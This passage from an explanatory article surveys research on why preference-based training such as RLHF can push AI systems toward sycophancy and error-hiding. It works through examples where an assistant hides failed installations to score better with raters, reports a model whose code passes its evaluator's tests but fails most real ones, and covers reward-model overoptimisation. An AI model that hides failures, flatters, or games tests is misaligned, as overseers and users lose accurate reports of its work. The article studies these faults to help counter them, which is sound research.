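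If a rater thinks such a silent log hides a failure with probability p, and r is the extra harm of hiding one, the rater scores the log 1 − p(5 + r). A visible failure always scores −4. Hiding a failure therefore scores better whenever p is below 5 / (5 + r), which is 50% when r is 5.

| What happened | True value | Score from a rater with 20% suspicion | Score from a rater with 60% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
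| Both programs installed | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Stopped after the driver | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Second installation failed, error visible | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Second installation failed, error hidden | −9 | −1 | −5 |

The trusting rater scores a hidden failure above an honest one, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors. The suspicious rater removes that incentive but also punishes an assistant that sensibly stopped after installing the driver. Suppose the second installation would succeed only one time in five. Attempting it is worth −1 on average, and stopping is worth 1. But the suspicious rater gives stopping a score of −5, so training favours the attempt even though stopping is better.

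Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means accepting a worse outcome in order to look good. They prove that if training picks a policy that only looks best instead of one that is best, the chosen policy must show at least one of these faults compared with the best one. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It allows for unlimited comparisons, so more data of the same kind would not help, and it also covers DPO.

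Their examples concern software, but flattery by omission could work similarly. If an assistant praises a business plan and leaves out a legal problem, a rater who doesn't know about the problem sees a pleasant answer that seems complete. A rater who suspects omissions everywhere might instead reward needless caveats.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for those beliefs. In small simulations, this produced the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. But in the driver example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. The raters' choices therefore can't show how those two outcomes differ in value, and some reward functions that fit every choice still favour hiding errors. Lang and colleagues suggest paying for full records on some tasks, or letting raters question the model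 about what it did. The second requires a reliable way to get true answers from the model, which they considered an unsolved problem.

### Pushing a learned reward too far

Even if raters judge every answer well, the reward model learns their judgment imperfectly, and training can exploit its mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this without paying for huge numbers of human ratings. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

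The true score, meaning the large model's, first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gain followed the curve

gain = d(a − b · d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = a / (2b) and is gone by d = a / b. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for example, the best result is a gain of 1 at d = 2, and at d = 4 the model is back where it started. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

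Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. Suppose a reward is true quality plus an unrelated error, with both normally distributed and equally variable. An answer that scores 4 points above average would then be expected to have a true quality only 2 points above average. The error halves the benefit of optimisation but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that either the errors were not normally distributed or something besides random error contributed to the fall.

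In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It didn't give a better true score at the same distance from the base policy, though this may depend on the settings. Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. The paper's sequel, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted DPO and its relatives, using GPT-4's judgments as a substitute for the true score.

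More comparisons help, but slowly. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the average improvement in true reward can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ measures how much the quality of answers varies, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A developer with few comparisons gains nothing by allowing more divergence, and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

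Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. If p and the constants are left out, that 500-fold increase in data raises the limit by only about 40%. The predicted curve fitted the results very well, but for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The growth was still slow when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

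In all these experiments, the preferences themselves count as the truth. If raters like agreement, a reward model trained on more of their comparisons reproduces that preference more accurately. Extra data can reduce the errors that training exploits, but it can't remove a bias that the raters share. Training can also exploit the mistakes of an agreement detector or an AI judge, so over-optimisation isn't specific to preferences. The risk of over-optimisation is a good reason to optimise less hard, but only a weak argument that preferences in particular must lead to sycophancy.

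### One score for raters who disagree

Raters who can check everything may still want different things, but the reward model gives each answer a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the reward ranks each answer by its average rate of wins against the others, a voting rule called the Borda count.

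Suppose three raters compare four replies to a user who plans to open a café.

| Reply | Raters 1 and 2 | Rater 3 | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: names the main flaw and suggests a fix | 1st | 4th | 6 of 9 |
| B: praises the plan and mentions the flaw in passing | 2nd | 1st | 7 of 9 |
| C: only praises the plan | 3rd | 2nd | 4 of 9 |
| D: rambles about coffee | 4th | 3rd | 1 of 9 |

Reply B gets the highest reward, although two of the three raters prefer A to B and only one likes B best. Under strong optimisation, the assistant will give replies like B nearly every time.

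Rater 3 may not believe that rambling about coffee is better than useful criticism, and may have put A last to get B. Had this rater put A second, A would have won eight comparisons and B seven. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, the Borda count can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences, and the stored data would not show that a rater had done so.

In this example, better comparisons would solve the problem. If the developer leaves out the two weakest replies, A beats B by two votes to one. Giving each user a separate reward would avoid the averaging, but models that know more about a user tend to agree with that user's mistakes more often.

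Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where raters disagree. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of rating preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of the jailbreaks tested, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Judging answers by the low end of their estimated range cut this to 13.4% in the better version of the new model, while accuracy at predicting which answer raters found more helpful fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

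The same rule probably would not reduce flattery. In the café example, the raters disagree most about the frank reply, which two of them rank first and the third ranks last. A rule that avoids low scores would probably choose B again. Caution about disagreement makes sense when the danger is a harmful answer, but an honest correction is often the answer that people disagree about.

Raters can also reject answers for different reasons. Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, proposes separate scores for factual error, formatting, and openness about uncertainty, so that a model isn't penalised in the same way for being wrong and for interrupting the flow of a conversation. Parris hasn't tested the idea. Developers would still have to decide how much each score counts when no answer does well on all of them. OpenAI's April 2025 update showed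 how easily a new signal can upset that balance.

### Wanting an answer and benefiting from it

A vote counts the same whether the rater barely cares or has a great deal to lose. Suppose one reply leaves users as they were, while another helps half of them by 3 points and harms the rest by 1, for an average benefit of 1. Now suppose the second reply instead helps half by 1 point and harms the rest by 3, for an average loss of 1. If people vote for the reply that is better for them, both cases produce an even split. Siththaranjan and colleagues use these two cases to prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

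They also describe an imaginary assistant for American students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for their studies. Training on users' votes makes the assistant mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college. Flattery may similarly please many users a little while seriously harming a few.

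*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures such losses as distortion, which is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the trained policy delivers. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the reward is highest for an answer with an average benefit of 2.8, even though 60% of people prefer another answer whose average benefit is 6. A policy that always gave the highest-reward answer would have a distortion of 6/2.8, or about 2.1.

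Asking people how much an answer helped them and averaging their replies would solve this in theory. In practice, people may not know how much it helped, as with the users who gave higher ratings to advice that left them less willing to apologise. Feedback given later is better when the consequences have become visible, but many never become visible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that preferences are a poor stand-in for what people value. They think an assistant should follow standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should help set those standards. An editor, for instance, owes a writer an honest opinion of a manuscript even if the writer hopes for praise.

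The argument becomes stronger if an assistant can change what its users want. A new user might value frank criticism at 2 and praise at 1, then, after months of praise from the assistant, value praise at 3 and criticism at 0. The assistant should have been franker according to the original preferences, but it did well according to the later ones. Collecting more comparisons can't settle which set of preferences should count, and judging in hindsight would apply the later set.

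How often this happens is unclear. The experiments on personal conflicts were too short to show whether people who receive flattery come to want more of it.

A role-based standard, such as OpenAI's wish for "a firm sounding board", also depends on human judgment, because someone has to decide whether a particular reply was firm enough. But raters then judge whether the reply did its job instead of which reply they liked, and they can do that even when the answer goes against their own taste.

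### Learning from what is wrong

Quan Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that developers should mainly ask raters what is wrong with an answer, rather than which answer is better. Choosing the better answer means weighing accuracy, tone, detail and much else, and the right balance changes with the user. The answers people like often agree with them, so a model can easily mistake agreement for quality. By contrast, a rater can check for false statements separately from these other qualities. Each new prohibition rules out more answers and never readmits any, so Cheng expects that with enough prohibitions, the remaining answers will be acceptable.

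This is a position paper with no new experiments. Its best support comes from studies on mathematics problems, where penalising wrong solutions without rewarding right ones worked about as well as standard reinforcement learning. In mathematics, however, a program can check which solutions are wrong.

In tests by Sharma and colleagues, a Claude model gave in to users most readily. Yet Cheng cites the same study for the claim that Claude, which Anthropic trained partly on written principles, is less sycophantic than other assistants.

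Cheng also predicts that more capable models will be less sycophantic, because they have learned more about what to avoid. Shapira and colleagues say earlier research shows that sycophancy tends to rise with model size. GPT-5 is both more capable and less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but OpenAI trained it against sycophancy, so the comparison doesn't show whether greater capability made it less sycophantic.

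Negative examples can make a model more sycophantic. With OLMo 3's strong-weak pairs, DPO raised sycophancy much more than fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, so the rejected answers contributed to the increase. This shows that training a model on what to avoid isn't safe in itself, since the result depends on what the rejected answers have in common. The comparison doesn't directly test Cheng's proposal, because the rejected answers came from a weak model and nobody had judged them to be wrong.

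The argument that prohibitions eventually leave only good answers also has a gap. When a user plans to treat flu with antibiotics, the reply "It's sensible to take flu seriously, so get plenty of rest" contains no false statement, but it lets the user carry on with a useless treatment. To rule it out, a developer has to add a positive requirement that the assistant raise important corrections, and what counts as important depends on the situation.

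Cheng concedes that helpfulness and tone may be hard to capture in negative rules, and suggests using prohibitions for facts, logic and safety, and preferences for everything else. This division could well reduce open agreement with known falsehoods, but preferences would still govern most unearned praise and one-sided personal advice.

### Checkers, written principles and AI help for raters

When raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the most direct response is to check the answers and reward the correct ones. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. For questions with known answers, a developer can use the same kind of reward against sycophancy by challenging the model's correct answer and rewarding the model for keeping it.

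However, a checker can only catch faults that its tests cover. The programming reward in the same study was also checkable, but it used only the two easiest tests. One program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was the kind that evaluators usually recognised as wrong at once. Tests also can't determine how much praise a poem deserves or whether someone should apologise to their sister.

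Written principles can cover such cases, because they can describe a good reply without listing the right answers. They also let a developer state openly that honesty comes before approval, and let other people object. But somebody has to apply them. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, and an AI judge can favour agreement because of a badly worded rubric or its own bias. Written principles also can't make people agree about what a good reply is, though they do make the disagreement easier to see.

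AI helps raters most when they lack information. A model can look up facts, criticise an answer, write harder tests for a program or argue the other side. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had tested few of these methods on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones raters most need help with. None of these methods would do much to stop a rater from knowingly choosing a false answer because it sounds kinder.
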